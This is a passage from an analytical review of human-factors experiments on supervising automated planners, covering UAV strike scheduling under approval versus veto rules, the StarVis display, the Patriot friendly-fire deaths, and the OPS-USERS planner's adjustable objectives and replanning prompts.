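Seeing an alternative did not protect those pilots either. It seems to matter more whether the display includes a measure of what is wrong with the draft. On the lunar display, every edit produced a new total cost, and people improved their paths as long as that cost was correct. Layton's pilots could compare fuel, time and turbulence, but the screen showed no figure for the chance that two storms would merge. They had to judge that themselves, and little on the display prompted them to consider it. Layton and colleagues suggested having the computer show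 the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them, but warned that pilots might consider only the routes on offer and miss a better one.

The pilots' third case is the only task here in which people clearly knew something the software did not, because pilots know how unpredictable summer thunderstorms over Texas can be. In the rescue and lunar experiments, people mostly made corrections that a stronger algorithm would not have needed. In the third case, where human knowledge was essential, six of the ten pilots with the automatic version avoided the poor route, compared with nine of the ten who sketched. That difference is too small to establish whether the draft led more pilots to choose the poor route.

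The effort an edit takes affects whether people try it. Moving one waypoint or raising the altitude of one leg takes seconds, and most of the lunar participants worked this way. Such edits are enough when the draft is roughly right. But small adjustments to the eastern route would not have led a pilot to the western one, because every route in between ran through the storms. He had to start again or change the limits he had set. The automatic version made changing the limits easy, and if a pilot allowed light turbulence and light precipitation, the computer proposed the western route.

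## Approval and veto when one person supervises several UAVs

An operator supervising several armed UAVs may have to fire a weapon from one while steering another around a new threat, whereas someone replanning a single route can give it full attention. Software can warn the operator in advance when tasks will overlap, or it can fire the weapon itself unless the operator vetoes it. Cummings and Mitchell tested both kinds of help in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*. Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) describe the same experiment at greater length in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, and the two accounts differ on some important results.

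### How a delay to one target affects the next

The experiment used a simulation called MAUVE, in which one operator supervised four UAVs on a mission to destroy air defences. The UAVs flew themselves along preplanned routes. Each target had a thirty-second window, with ten seconds to arm the weapon and twenty to fire it. Real strikes have such windows because friendly forces may be in the area at other times. The original plan brought every UAV to its target thirty seconds before the window opened.

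Suppose UAV 1 has to attack a radar station at 12:05:00 and a launcher at 12:08:00, with a two-minute flight between them. UAV 2 also has a target at 12:05:00, so the operator must arm two weapons in the same ten seconds. The operator can ask headquarters to delay the radar station's attack window by a minute. UAV 1 then leaves the radar station at 12:06:30 instead of 12:05:30 and reaches the launcher at 12:08:30, just as the launcher's window closes. To attack the launcher, the operator needs a second delay, which may make that attack coincide with one by UAV 3.

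Headquarters approved nearly every request for a delay made fifteen minutes ahead, but the chance of approval fell to zero as the deadline approached. An operator who wanted to rearrange the schedule therefore had to start early, when it was least certain which conflicts would occur.

### Four displays and twelve operators

Cummings and Mitchell compared four displays, to which they assigned levels on the ten-level scale.

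| Display | What the software did | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Listed each UAV's coming targets, deadlines, arrival times and next expected action in a table | 1 |
| Passive | Showed the same information as a coloured timeline for each UAV | 2 |
| Active | Highlighted periods on the timelines when several UAVs would need the operator at once, and recommended delaying a target | 4 |
| Super-active | Showed the plain timelines, and armed and fired the weapons unless the operator objected | 6 |

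With the super-active display, a countdown box appeared up to thirty seconds before the computer armed or fired a weapon, and the operator could use it to cancel the action. With the other three displays, the operator gave each arm and fire command. The original plan had 19 targets, so an operator who attacked them all had to give 38 commands in half an hour, or one about every 47 seconds.

Cummings and Mitchell treat the active display as the closest of the four to management by consent, but its operators carried out every attack themselves, with advice about timing, rather than approving attacks that the computer proposed. The super-active display automated the attacks and gave no such advice. Comparing the two doesn't show whether approval works better than a veto, because the software did a different job in each.

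Twelve people took part, three per display. They were students, officer cadets and serving military personnel, and nine had flown aircraft. After at least 90 minutes of training, each person completed two half-hour sessions with the same display. The calm session had seven unexpected events, such as a new threat area or an order to leave a target alone. The busy session had thirteen, some less than a minute apart. The researchers scored each session out of 1,000, with points for destroying the right targets and photographing the damage, and deductions for attacking forbidden targets, flying through threats and returning late.

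In the calm session, scores did not differ significantly between the displays. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that operators' strategies were fairly robust when workload was low. However, a comparison of groups of three can detect only very large differences, so the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the displays were equally good.

Scores were lower in the busy session (p = .001), and lowest with the active display. Cummings and Mitchell write that the active group did significantly worse than every other group, but the longer report by Mitchell and colleagues gives a significant difference only between the active and super-active groups (p = .032). The overall effect of the display was not significant (p = .076).

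Some operators became overloaded in the busy session. One concentrated on two UAVs at a time and missed three targets. Another tried to manage all four and missed six targets. He left one UAV circling over a target for nearly five minutes before noticing. When he gave up on that UAV's remaining targets, he handled the other three UAVs much better. Cummings and Mitchell conclude that temporarily neglecting some UAVs works better than dividing attention among all of them. The two cases illustrate this idea, but the second operator may have been less skilled.

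### Why predictions of a busy period did not help

The active group asked for far more delays than the others. In the busy session, its members made an average of 27 requests, compared with 16 in the passive group, 12 in the super-active group and 5 in the manual group. Cummings and Mitchell argue that the highlighted periods led operators to try to perfect the whole schedule and neglect UAVs that needed immediate attention.

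The display contributed to this by showing all predicted conflicts in the same way. A conflict expected within five minutes was likely to happen, while one ten or fifteen minutes away was much less certain. The researchers had told the operators this, but under pressure the operators treated the predictions as equally likely. They also kept requesting a particular delay until the last moment, as though headquarters might still agree, and seldom considered how a delay would affect later targets. Mitchell and colleagues observed that operators in the manual group asked for delays only when they were about to miss a deadline, and never to spread out their work.

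The number of requests is only indirect evidence that operators fixated on the whole schedule. The active display recommended delays, so its operators may have made more requests partly because they followed the computer's advice. The software searched for a way to relieve one busy period without checking whether the change would create another. An operator who accepted each recommendation could therefore revise the schedule repeatedly without intending to perfect it.

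Operators who were already behind also had more reason to ask for delays, so it is hard to tell whether the requests caused the low scores. The share of requests that headquarters approved did not differ significantly between displays and was, if anything, higher with the active display than with the table. Last-minute requests with little chance of approval are therefore unlikely to explain the whole difference in scores. The researchers' observations still make it plausible that the predictions distracted people, but the experiment can't separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the recommendations.

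### Automatic firing and the forbidden targets

The super-active group had the highest scores. It spent less of the session with at least one UAV waiting for attention than the manual group did (p = .022), and its differences from the passive and active groups were close to significance. One would expect this when a computer fires each weapon on time.

It is less clear whether automatic firing improved operators' situation awareness. Cummings and Mitchell say they measured it by the answers to questions in a chat box. Mitchell and colleagues report that those answers did not agree with the experimenters' ratings, so they discarded the answers and used the ratings. The two accounts give the same p-values, which suggests that both used the ratings.

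Operators' understanding of the current situation was rated by how often a UAV took several hits in a threat area without the operator reacting, and by how long UAVs lingered at targets because the operator had lost track of them. The super-active group had the best rating, but automatic firing reduces lingering whether or not the operator understands what is happening. The group was no better than the others at predicting what would happen next.

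The two measures of workload also conflict. Operators' own ratings did not differ significantly between displays, but their response times to the chat questions did, with the manual and super-active groups taking longer than the passive and active groups. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that people who no longer fired the weapons had to work harder mentally to follow events. Another possible explanation is that the passive and active groups saw the questions sooner, because the chat box was on the same screen as the timelines and they looked at that screen almost exclusively.

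Mitchell and colleagues also sorted the waiting time by cause, and attributed 63% of it in the calm session and 72% in the busy one to operators not realising that a UAV needed them. They infer that more autonomy cannot remove the limit on how many vehicles one person can supervise, because someone still has to keep track of events. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* later reported an estimated limit of five UAVs for this kind of mission. The 63% and 72% figures are probably too high, because Mitchell and colleagues put a delay in this category whenever the operator was neither working on the UAV nor about to turn to it from another one. That would include delays for a UAV that an overloaded operator had deliberately abandoned.

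The strikes on forbidden targets matter most for the choice between approval and veto. During each session, headquarters called off some attacks with a red chat message and a sound. Operators still destroyed eight forbidden targets, seven of them in the busy session. The super-active group destroyed more of them than the passive and active groups. Cummings and Mitchell take this as evidence of automation bias, because the operators let the computer fire without checking its actions against the updated orders.

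But the manual group destroyed more forbidden targets than any other group, and its members fired every weapon themselves. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that these operators were too busy, or too absorbed in a fixed routine of scanning the table, to act on the new orders. The super-active group may have made some of its errors for similar reasons. There were only eight errors, and the differences between displays were far from significant (p = .878), so the experiment provides very little evidence that the veto rule caused any of them.

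The operators' use of the veto is also evidence against simple complacency. The super-active group correctly cancelled an arming or firing thirteen times, but used the countdown box only five of those times. The other eight times, they removed the target from the UAV's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues see this as a sign that the operators understood the situation. An operator who removes a target as soon as the order arrives doesn't have to notice a countdown later, so designers should not judge a veto system only by how often people press the veto button.

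Mitchell and colleagues thought the passive display offered the best balance of benefits and drawbacks, even though the super-active display had the highest scores. The passive group performed at least moderately well on every measure and tied with the active group for the fewest strikes on forbidden targets. Cummings and Mitchell suggest reserving management by exception for missions such as reconnaissance, where a wrong automatic action does less harm.

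### StarVis: one UAV's schedule or all four

The poor results with the active display led to a second experiment. In *Decision Support Design for Workload Mitigation in Human Supervisory Control*, Brzezinski and Cummings (2006) replaced the heavy highlighting with dashed boxes to mark conflicts. They also added a bar showing whether headquarters had a low, medium or high chance of approving a delay. Then they designed a visual aid, StarVis, to help operators see the consequences of a delay before they requested it.

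StarVis places a grey rectangle beside each UAV's timeline. When the schedule has a problem, triangles grow from the rectangle. Triangles on the left represent late arrivals, and those on the right represent conflicts with other UAVs' targets. A triangle's vertical position shows the targets' priority, and its height shows how many targets are affected. An operator can see at a glance which UAV has the most problems.

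Operators could also tick a target to see what would happen if headquarters delayed it, and yellow triangles showed the predicted problems. Brzezinski and Cummings built two versions of this feature.

- In the local version, the yellow triangles showed the effect only on the UAV assigned to that target. The operator could tick one target for each UAV, so if targets of UAV 1 and UAV 2 clashed, the operator could compare delaying one with delaying the other.
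- In the quasi-global version, ticking a target showed the effect on all four UAVs. The operator could tick several targets to see their combined effect, but could not see two alternatives side by side.

Fifteen students and young professionals took part, none with military experience. Five used each version, and the other five used the redesigned timelines alone. As before, each person completed a calm session and a busy one.

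People with the local version of StarVis scored higher than those with no aid (p = .028) and those with the quasi-global version (p = .003). The quasi-global version was not significantly better or worse than no aid. The local group also received higher ratings for situation awareness, and those ratings barely fell in the busy session. Replies to chat questions did not indicate that either version increased workload. The local group destroyed no forbidden targets, though such strikes were too rare for the difference to be significant.

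Brzezinski and Cummings attribute the difference to the amount of information operators had to process. Ticking one target in the quasi-global version could change the shapes beside all four timelines, so the operator had to examine each shape and weigh the problems against one another to decide whether to delay. Operators using this version repeatedly ticked and unticked the same target to compare the schedule before and after the delay, which those using the local version did not do. Operators with the local version saw less of the consequences, but enough to make a satisfactory choice quickly and return to the UAVs.

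This account fits what the researchers saw, but the local version showed less information and also let people compare alternatives side by side. A display that showed at once how two alternatives would each affect all four UAVs might have worked as well or better, but nobody tested one. The experiment therefore gives good reason to avoid the quasi-global version of StarVis, but weaker reason to hide a decision's wider consequences from operators.

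It is also uncertain whether the local version improved people's decisions in the way its designers intended. The best performer in the experiment had the local version but said he hardly used it, because he did the same things in his head. With only five people in the group, one talented person makes a large difference to its results. Some participants also found StarVis hard to understand, and the training documents did not explain it sufficiently.

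The operators who performed best tried to fix late arrivals and left many conflicts alone. This was sensible, because a UAV that arrives late will miss its target, while a conflict only means that the operator will be busy. Fixing late arrivals correlated with higher scores about as strongly in the group without StarVis (r = .715) as in the local group (r = .721), but hardly at all in the quasi-global group (r = .102). Brzezinski and Cummings's claim that only the local group followed this strategy is therefore inconsistent with their own results. The strategy can't explain why the local group outperformed the group without StarVis, although the absence of this strategy may help explain why the quasi-global group did not.

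Two later articles reach the same conclusion. *The Impact of Intelligent Aiding for Multiple Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Schedule Management* (Cummings, Brzezinski and Lee, 2007) found that aids with a more local scope produced better performance, and suggests that displays of higher-level information can overwhelm operators. *Global vs. local decision support for multiple independent UAV schedule management* (Cummings and Brzezinski, 2010) reports results that closely match those of 2006. The articles appear to draw on the same experiments, so they do not independently confirm the conclusion.

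### Consent and exception in other experiments

The Air Force experiments compared approval and veto more directly. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) had people supervise up to four simulated UAVs under manual control, management by consent (approval) or management by exception (veto), and also varied the accuracy of the decision aid. According to Cummings and Mitchell's summary, management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness. When the system became less reliable, operators trusted it less as the number of UAVs grew. *Automation Architecture* reports that trust was higher when people took an active part in planning and carrying out decisions.

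Ruff, Calhoun and colleagues compared consent and exception again in 2004, and the MIT laboratory's publications give conflicting accounts of the results. Cummings and Mitchell write that the advantage of consent disappeared in the later study, but *Automation Architecture* cites both studies as evidence that consent was superior. If Cummings and Mitchell are right, consent did better in only one of the two Air Force experiments and should be treated as promising but unconfirmed.

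Consent did best in the Air Force's 2002 experiment, but the active display, which Cummings and Mitchell consider its nearest equivalent, did worst at MIT. The conflict is probably smaller than it looks, because operators using the active display did not have to approve attacks. Cummings and Mitchell add that the Air Force researchers assigned one level of automation to flying, navigation and mission management together, whereas the MIT experiment automated flying throughout, kept navigation support constant and varied only the help with the mission. The experiments are therefore hard to compare, since approving every change of course is a different task from deciding only when to attack.

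Neither set of experiments showed performance rising steadily with the level of automation. The Air Force operators did not clearly do better under management by exception than under management by consent. At MIT, operators with a plain table did about as well as those with timelines, and those who also received predictions and advice did worse.

Requiring operators to approve a proposal does not ensure that they examine it, and approving out of habit provides no more protection than ignoring a veto countdown. *Automation Architecture* describes experiments by Dunlap and colleagues (2006) in which software proposed targets and routes for four, six or eight armed UAVs. The operator could accept a proposal, reject it or submit an alternative. The proposals were usually correct, and operators began accepting them automatically. At higher levels of automation, they destroyed more targets that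 they should have left alone.

### When inaction is the safer default

Which rule is better when the operator is too busy to respond depends on how often the computer is right and how much harm a wrong attack does. Let *q* be the proportion of the computer's proposed attacks that are right, *V* the value of a right attack and *L* the harm from a wrong one. A proposal that the operator never answers is worth nothing under management by consent, while under management by exception its average value is

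*q* × *V* − (1 − *q*) × *L*

This is positive when

*L* / *V* < *q* / (1 − *q*)

Suppose headquarters calls off three of 19 planned attacks and the operator misses all three messages. The computer's plan is then right in 16 of the 19 cases, so *q* / (1 − *q*) is 16/3, or about 5.3. Letting the computer fire is better on average unless a wrong attack does more than 5.3 times as much harm as a right one does good.

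The MAUVE scoring system deducted 45 points for a strike on a forbidden target, the same number that Brzezinski and Cummings give as the average value of a correct strike. *L* and *V* were therefore about equal, and automatic firing would have earned points even with nobody watching. This helps explain how the super-active group could score highest despite its wrong strikes. A commander who considered an attack on friendly troops twenty times as bad as a missed target would prefer to require consent in the same situation.

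The calculation applies only to proposals that the operator doesn't review, and it leaves out how the rule affects the operator's behaviour. People may check less carefully when the computer will act without them, but having to approve every action may leave them too busy to check anything properly.

### The Patriot deaths and the fifteen-second veto

In 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The operators had about fifteen seconds to veto a launch. *Automation Architecture* presents the deaths as an example of automation bias in actual operations, and argues that, given laboratory results, it was unsurprising that the operators did not use the veto.

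The same account also lists the faulty displays and poor training as causes, which makes automation bias harder to establish. If the display shows a friendly aircraft as a threat, the operator may have no readily available evidence against the computer's solution, so even a careful person could mistakenly believe the display.

More time would have helped only if the crews could have used it to learn more, for instance by asking another unit whether it had aircraft in the area. Better training might have taught them when to doubt the display. Requiring approval would have prevented the launches only if the crews had been uncertain enough to withhold it.

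MAUVE's operators had thirty seconds to veto an attack, twice as long as the Patriot crews, and their displays correctly showed which targets were forbidden. Some still let the computer destroy those targets, so accurate information and more time do not guarantee a veto. To compare approval with veto, researchers would have to give equally trained crews the same false track and the same amount of time, then require approval from half of them and give the other half a veto. The Patriot deaths cannot be used for that comparison because the short veto time, faulty displays and poor training all occurred together.

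## Setting the planner's objectives and the timing of replans

Operators in the MAUVE experiments could order, delay or cancel an attack, but they could not tell the software which goals mattered most. MIT researchers later built a simulation in which operators could change the planner's goals during a mission. They also used it to vary how often the software prompted operators to review a new plan, and to measure what operators' corrections added to the planner's work.

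### One operator, four vehicles and ten hidden targets

The simulation, OPS-USERS, gives one operator a fixed-wing UAV, a rotary-wing UAV, an unmanned boat and an armed UAV. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a version with ten hidden targets, all slow-moving tanks or boats. People have also used the same displays to control small real aircraft and ground vehicles.

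The unarmed vehicles search the area. When one finds a target, the operator looks at the sensor image, classifies the target as hostile, friendly or unknown, and gives it a priority. The vehicles then track it. The armed UAV can attack a hostile target only after the operator approves the launch. Orders and intelligence arrive in a chat box.

Because the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves, the operator cannot send a particular vehicle anywhere. If the operator thinks a bay needs searching, he creates a search task there, and one of the vehicles takes the task if it can.

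When the planner finds a clearly better plan, defined as a predicted improvement of 5% in one experiment and 10% in another, a button flashes green and a sound plays. Clicking the button opens a comparison screen with three coloured shapes representing the current schedule, the planner's proposal and a working copy that the operator can change. Each shape is fuller for a better plan and shows how much area the vehicles would search and what share of the high-, medium- and low-priority tasks they would carry out.

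The working copy starts out identical to the proposal. To test a change, the operator drags an unassigned task into the middle of the screen, and the planner recalculates the schedule. If the vehicles lack the time or fuel, or have more important work, the task moves back out of the middle. The operator then accepts the proposal or the working copy, or keeps the current schedule. This is management by consent, with the added option of editing the proposal. Until the operator approves a new plan, the vehicles continue with the last one, though they can swap tasks with one another without the operator's approval.

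### How the vehicles divide the tasks

The vehicles use the consensus-based bundle algorithm, which works like an auction without an auctioneer. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2012) explains the algorithm's two alternating phases.

1. Each vehicle selects the set of tasks that would earn it the highest reward.
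2. It bids on each task. The bid is the amount by which adding the task would raise the score of the vehicle's own plan.
3. Neighbouring vehicles exchange their bids, and each disputed task goes to the highest bidder.
4. The vehicles select and bid again, and they repeat the process until no two of them claim the same task.

For example, suppose a tank and a boat both need tracking. The fixed-wing UAV is close to the tank, which would add 8 points to its plan, and going on to the boat would add another 3. The rotary-wing UAV is closer to the boat, which would add 6 points to its plan, and going on to the tank would add another 5. Both aircraft bid on both targets. The fixed-wing UAV wins the tank by 8 to 5, and the rotary-wing UAV wins the boat by 6 to 3. In the next round, each can use its spare time to bid on something else.

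The vehicles can divide the tasks using only their bids, without knowing each other's positions or routes. The algorithm assigns each vehicle a series of tasks rather than only its next one, and it could plan ten tasks for four vehicles in less than a second. It always ends without conflicts if messages can pass between all the vehicles, directly or through others, but the plan may not be the best one possible.

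A vehicle with time to spare searches for new targets. The planner divides the map into cells and keeps an estimate of the probability that each cell contains an undiscovered target. If *p* is that probability and a vehicle observes a fraction *f* of the cell without finding anything, the new probability is

*p* × (1 − *f*)

If a cell has a 10% chance of containing a target, that chance drops to 5% when a vehicle has observed half of the cell. The planner also spreads some of each cell's probability to neighbouring cells over time, because an undiscovered target may have moved.

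The planner chooses the search path with the highest total probability of revealing new targets, but it plans only four waypoints ahead. The number of possible paths grows exponentially with their length. If a vehicle had five choices at each waypoint, there would be 625 paths of four waypoints and 390,625 paths of eight. With this limit, a vehicle may keep searching nearby ground while a more promising area lies outside its planning range. The operator can see the whole map and create a search task in the distant area.

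### How the weights decide between two plans

The planner also needs an objective function to compare plans. The original one in OPS-USERS counted the tasks the vehicles would carry out, weighted them by priority, and accounted for how quickly vehicles could reach them. Its designers fixed the weights in advance.

If a planner scores two plans from 0 to 1 on finding new targets and on tracking known ones, the weights given to those two objectives can decide which plan ranks higher.

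| Plan | Finding | Tracking | Total if finding has weight 0.7 and tracking 0.3 | Total if the weights are reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.59 | 0.71 |

The first total for plan A is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.72. Plan A scores higher when finding targets has more than about 56% of the total weight, and plan B scores higher when it has less. If a commander's priority changes from finding to tracking but the weights stay the same, the planner will keep proposing plan A even though the operator now needs plan B. An operator who cannot change the weights has to reject the proposal or rearrange tasks until the schedule resembles plan B.

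*Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010) reports that about 35% of participants in an earlier OPS-USERS experiment found the planner frustrating, and that a few wanted to change how it worked. One participant wrote that "the algorithm does its own thing most of the time". Marquez, who had worked on the lunar path-planning experiment, also concluded that users of her planning aid should be able to change its cost function and see how the path changed.

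In the MIT missile-assignment task, operators could already choose and rank Automatch's criteria, but they had minutes to plan. In an experiment that Clare also describes, Forest and colleagues gave people sliders for five factors in a plan for several UAVs: target value, risk, missile use, distance and time. The instructions stressed target value and time, and the best plans on those two measures came from an interface without the sliders. In interviews, participants said they had also considered other factors, including how much risk they would tolerate. They gave their highest ratings to the interface with the most control.

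Only six people took part, and their plans may have looked worse than they were because the scoring left out some of the goals they were pursuing. The same could happen with a Tomahawk coordinator's plans.

### Fixed, single and multiple objectives

Clare and colleagues tested adjustable objectives under more time pressure. They replaced the original objective function with one built from five goals.

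- **Area coverage:** the vehicles explore as much new ground as possible, ignoring the operator's search tasks and leaving known targets untracked.
- **Search and loiter tasks:** they search where the operator asks, and the armed UAV circles where the operator wants it.
- **Target tracking:** they follow the targets they have found.
- **Hostile destruction:** the armed UAV goes after hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking.
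- **Fuel efficiency:** they fly or sail more slowly and refuel less often.

A selected goal had a weight of 1, and an unselected goal had a weight of 0.05. Hostile destruction instead had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not schedule attacks without the operator's permission. The researchers did not let operators enter numbers, because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

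Thirty students and researchers took part, only one of whom had military experience. One group kept the original fixed objective function. A second could select one goal at a time, and a third could select any combination. Each person completed two 20-minute missions. In the standard mission, the orders were to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the changing mission, new orders arrived every five minutes. The last column shows the goals that seem to fit each order.

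| Minutes | Orders | Matching goals |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | Cover as much area as possible; destroy no hostile targets | Area coverage |
| 5–10 | Search two quadrants; second priority, track known targets; destroy no hostile targets | Search tasks, tracking |
| 10–15 | Track all targets closely; second priority, save fuel; third priority, destroy hostile targets | Tracking, fuel efficiency, destruction |
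| 15–20 | Destroy all hostile targets | Destruction |

In the second period, operators who could select only one goal had to choose between searching and tracking, while those with checkboxes could select both, but only with equal weights. Neither interface could therefore fully express a first and a second priority. In the earlier example, equal weights give plan B the higher score, 1.3 to 1.2, even if the operator cares slightly more about finding targets. Clare and colleagues suggest that a later version could let operators rank the goals or rate each one high, medium or low.

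The three groups did not differ significantly in the area they searched, the targets they found and tracked, or the hostile targets they destroyed. But operators with checkboxes liked having them, and rated their own performance higher than the fixed group (p < .001) and the single-goal group (p = .008) did. They were more confident than either group, but no more satisfied with the planner's plans.

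In the first five minutes of the changing mission, when the orders set one main goal, the single-goal group found more targets than the checkbox group (p = .02) and the fixed group (p = .012). But a person with checkboxes could give the planner exactly the same weights by ticking only area coverage, so the advantage, if it is real, probably came from making people commit to one goal. Clare and colleagues had also planned to examine the area searched in those minutes and the tracking between minutes 10 and 15, but they report no similar advantage on either measure.

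Three people in the single-goal group, and nobody in the other groups, broke the rules of engagement, the orders that said when they could attack, by destroying a hostile target in the first ten minutes. Each breach took two decisions, selecting hostile destruction and then approving the launch. Clare and colleagues think that switching objectives frequently made such mistakes more likely. The single-goal group changed its objectives an average of 28 times per mission, compared with 12 for the checkbox group, and changed them on two-thirds of its visits to the comparison screen.

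That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. With ten people in each group, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of about .21 for three breaches against none in the checkbox group, and about .03 if the other two groups are combined. The researchers say inexperience, poor training or the interface design might have been to blame. A designer could prevent this kind of mistake more directly by blocking launches while orders forbid them, whatever objectives the operator selects.

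The checkboxes didn't seem to add workload. The groups were equally busy by self-rating and utilization, and they spent about the same time on the comparison screen. In the changing mission, the checkbox group replied faster than the fixed group to both timed chat questions, and the single-goal group replied faster to one. Clare and colleagues interpret the faster replies as a sign of spare mental capacity, but that sign is uncertain because many Navy personnel in the Tomahawk capacity experiment answered messages quickly while neglecting more urgent work.

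Clare and colleagues also conclude that the checkboxes improved situation awareness. People with either kind of adjustable objective were better than the fixed group at reclassifying unknown targets when intelligence about them arrived. The groups also differed in how accurately they answered chat questions (p = .046). However, these tests treat each person's two missions as results from different people, which makes the p-values too small. In the worst case, where each person's two results are identical, the test statistics would shrink by about half. The differences in self-rated performance and confidence would remain significant, but neither difference in situation awareness would.

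Participants found 11% more targets in the changing mission than in the standard one. The new orders may have reminded them of their goals, as the researchers suggest. But the changing mission also began with an order to look for new targets, while the standard orders were to track and destroy, so participants may simply have followed the orders they were given.

Adjustable objectives did not make the planner fully understandable either. One person using the checkboxes thought the planner made obviously poor decisions and described having to trick it into doing things. Operators can use the objectives to specify what they want, but not to find out why a vehicle is idle while a task remains unassigned.

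### How often to ask for a new plan

An operator can change objectives only while looking at the comparison screen, which takes attention away from the map. If each review takes ten seconds, reviewing a plan every 30 seconds uses a third of the operator's time, while reviewing one every two minutes uses about 8%. But with two minutes between reviews, a new tracking task may have to wait that long for approval.

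*The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Cummings, Clare and Hart, 2010) tested how the frequency of prompts affects operators. The software prompted people every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. It could produce an improved plan about every ten seconds, but the researchers withheld the extra plans to keep the intervals regular. Participants could also open the comparison screen without a prompt. According to the companion paper by Cummings, How and colleagues, 31 participants each completed a ten-minute session at every interval.

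Rapid replanning led to higher workload and poorer performance. Nine of the 31 participants, whom the researchers called "consenters", generally reviewed plans when the software prompted them to. The other 22 followed the prompts only some of the time or mostly ignored them. Consenters performed significantly better and had a lower workload. Some people who ignored the prompts still replanned rapidly on a schedule of their own.

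The consenters followed the planner's timing for reviewing plans but used their own judgement about the plans themselves. They changed about 30% of the planner's proposals, usually slightly, after trying alternatives.

The consenters' better results don't show that following the prompts would have helped the other 22 participants. The consenters played more video games than average and had no military experience, and participants with military experience tended to have negative attitudes towards unmanned vehicles. Gaming skill could explain both their readiness to work with the planner and their higher scores. To separate the effect of gaming skill from that of following the prompts, an experimenter would have to train randomly chosen participants to follow them.

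Operator overload may not be the only reason that frequent replanning hurts performance. Even the consenters searched less area when prompted every 30 seconds than every 120 seconds (p = .002), although they were busy only 44% of the time on average, well below the 70% threshold from the Tomahawk experiment. Cummings and colleagues point out that vehicles search for new targets when they have nothing else to do. More frequent approvals release tracking and attack tasks sooner, which leaves the vehicles less time to search. Prompting people less often would then favour searching at the expense of other work, even if the operator were never overloaded.

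In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare and colleagues later let operators adjust the interval between replanning prompts. The 29 participants started at the same three intervals but could choose anything from 1 to 360 seconds or turn the prompts off. They changed the setting in 54 of 87 sessions. Those who started at 30 or 45 seconds tended to lengthen the interval, and those who started at 120 tended to shorten it, though the starting value still influenced their choice. The average setting was about 65 seconds after a 30-second start and 102 seconds after a 120-second start.

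Workload no longer differed between the three starting intervals, which suggests that people can use such a dial to regulate their workload. Participants still found the fewest targets when they started at 30 seconds and destroyed the most when they started at 45. Clare and colleagues take this to confirm that rapid prompting harms performance.

The study's other results make it doubtful that a short starting interval lowered performance by causing extra replanning or extra work. The starting interval had no significant effect on how often people actually replanned, on average, or on how busy they were. Frequent prompts might still have distracted people who ignored them. The sessions also used different scenarios, so if each starting interval always came with the same scenario, a slightly harder scenario could account for the difference in performance.

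The best interval also depends on the goal. Maere, Clare and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led the system to destroy more targets but track them less well, so they left open whether adjusting the interval was a benefit overall. Quicker approval explains the extra attacks, but by the same reasoning it should also have helped tracking. The worse tracking therefore needs another explanation.

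### What people added to the planner

Cummings and colleagues used the prompting experiment to estimate how much people improved on the planner's work. They compared the nine consenters with one "perfectly obedient" operator, who completed 27 sessions, nine at each interval. This operator opened the comparison screen at every prompt, accepted every proposal unchanged and never added a search task without being asked.

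| Measure | Consenters compared with the obedient operator |
|---|---|
| Area searched | Up to 30% more; no significant difference with prompts every 120 seconds |
| Targets found | More than 20% better at every interval, and up to 50% better |
| Time spent tracking targets | No measurable human improvement; the planner kept track of targets 79–99% of the time |
| Hostile targets destroyed | No significant difference (p = .974) |

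People helped with searching because the planner looked only a short distance ahead. The consenters could send vehicles to distant, unsearched areas, which the obedient operator never did on his own initiative. A planner that looked further ahead might have needed less of this help. Similarly, in Lin and Goodrich's complex scenario, students had less to improve when the program was more thorough. Tracking and attacking followed clearer rules than searching, and once someone had labelled a target as hostile, the planner could position the armed UAV without help.

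The 50% figure overstates what a typical operator would add. It is the largest gain on one measure, and it comes from nine people the researchers kept in the analysis because they had outperformed the other 22. The full group would have had a smaller advantage, and some of those who ignored the prompts may have done worse than the obedient operator. A navy should expect a smaller gain unless it can select and train operators to resemble the nine.

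The comparison also doesn't show which human contribution mattered, because the consenters both edited schedules and created search tasks, while the obedient operator did neither. An experimenter could separate the two by having one operator accept every schedule but add search tasks freely, and another edit schedules but add no search tasks. Describing the obedient operator's results as the planner working alone is also misleading, because a person still had to classify the targets and approve the attacks.

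### Lowering operators' initial trust

The consenters' results suggest that operators do best when they take the planner's proposals seriously but change some of them. How often they intervene may depend on how much they initially trust the planner. In *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015) tried to influence that trust through priming, or exposing people beforehand to something that shapes their expectations. Three groups received different priming before they flew simulated missions.

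The priming changed people's initial trust in the planner and how that trust developed during the missions. Frequent players of computer and video games were especially likely to trust the planner too much. Gamers primed to trust it less performed 10% better than those primed to trust it more.

In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people who played more games tended to be consenters and did better. Both results can be true if gamers are quick to work with a planner but sometimes accept too many of its proposals. Lower trust might then lead them to make more of the corrections that helped the consenters find targets. This is only a possible explanation, because the earlier experiment didn't manipulate trust.

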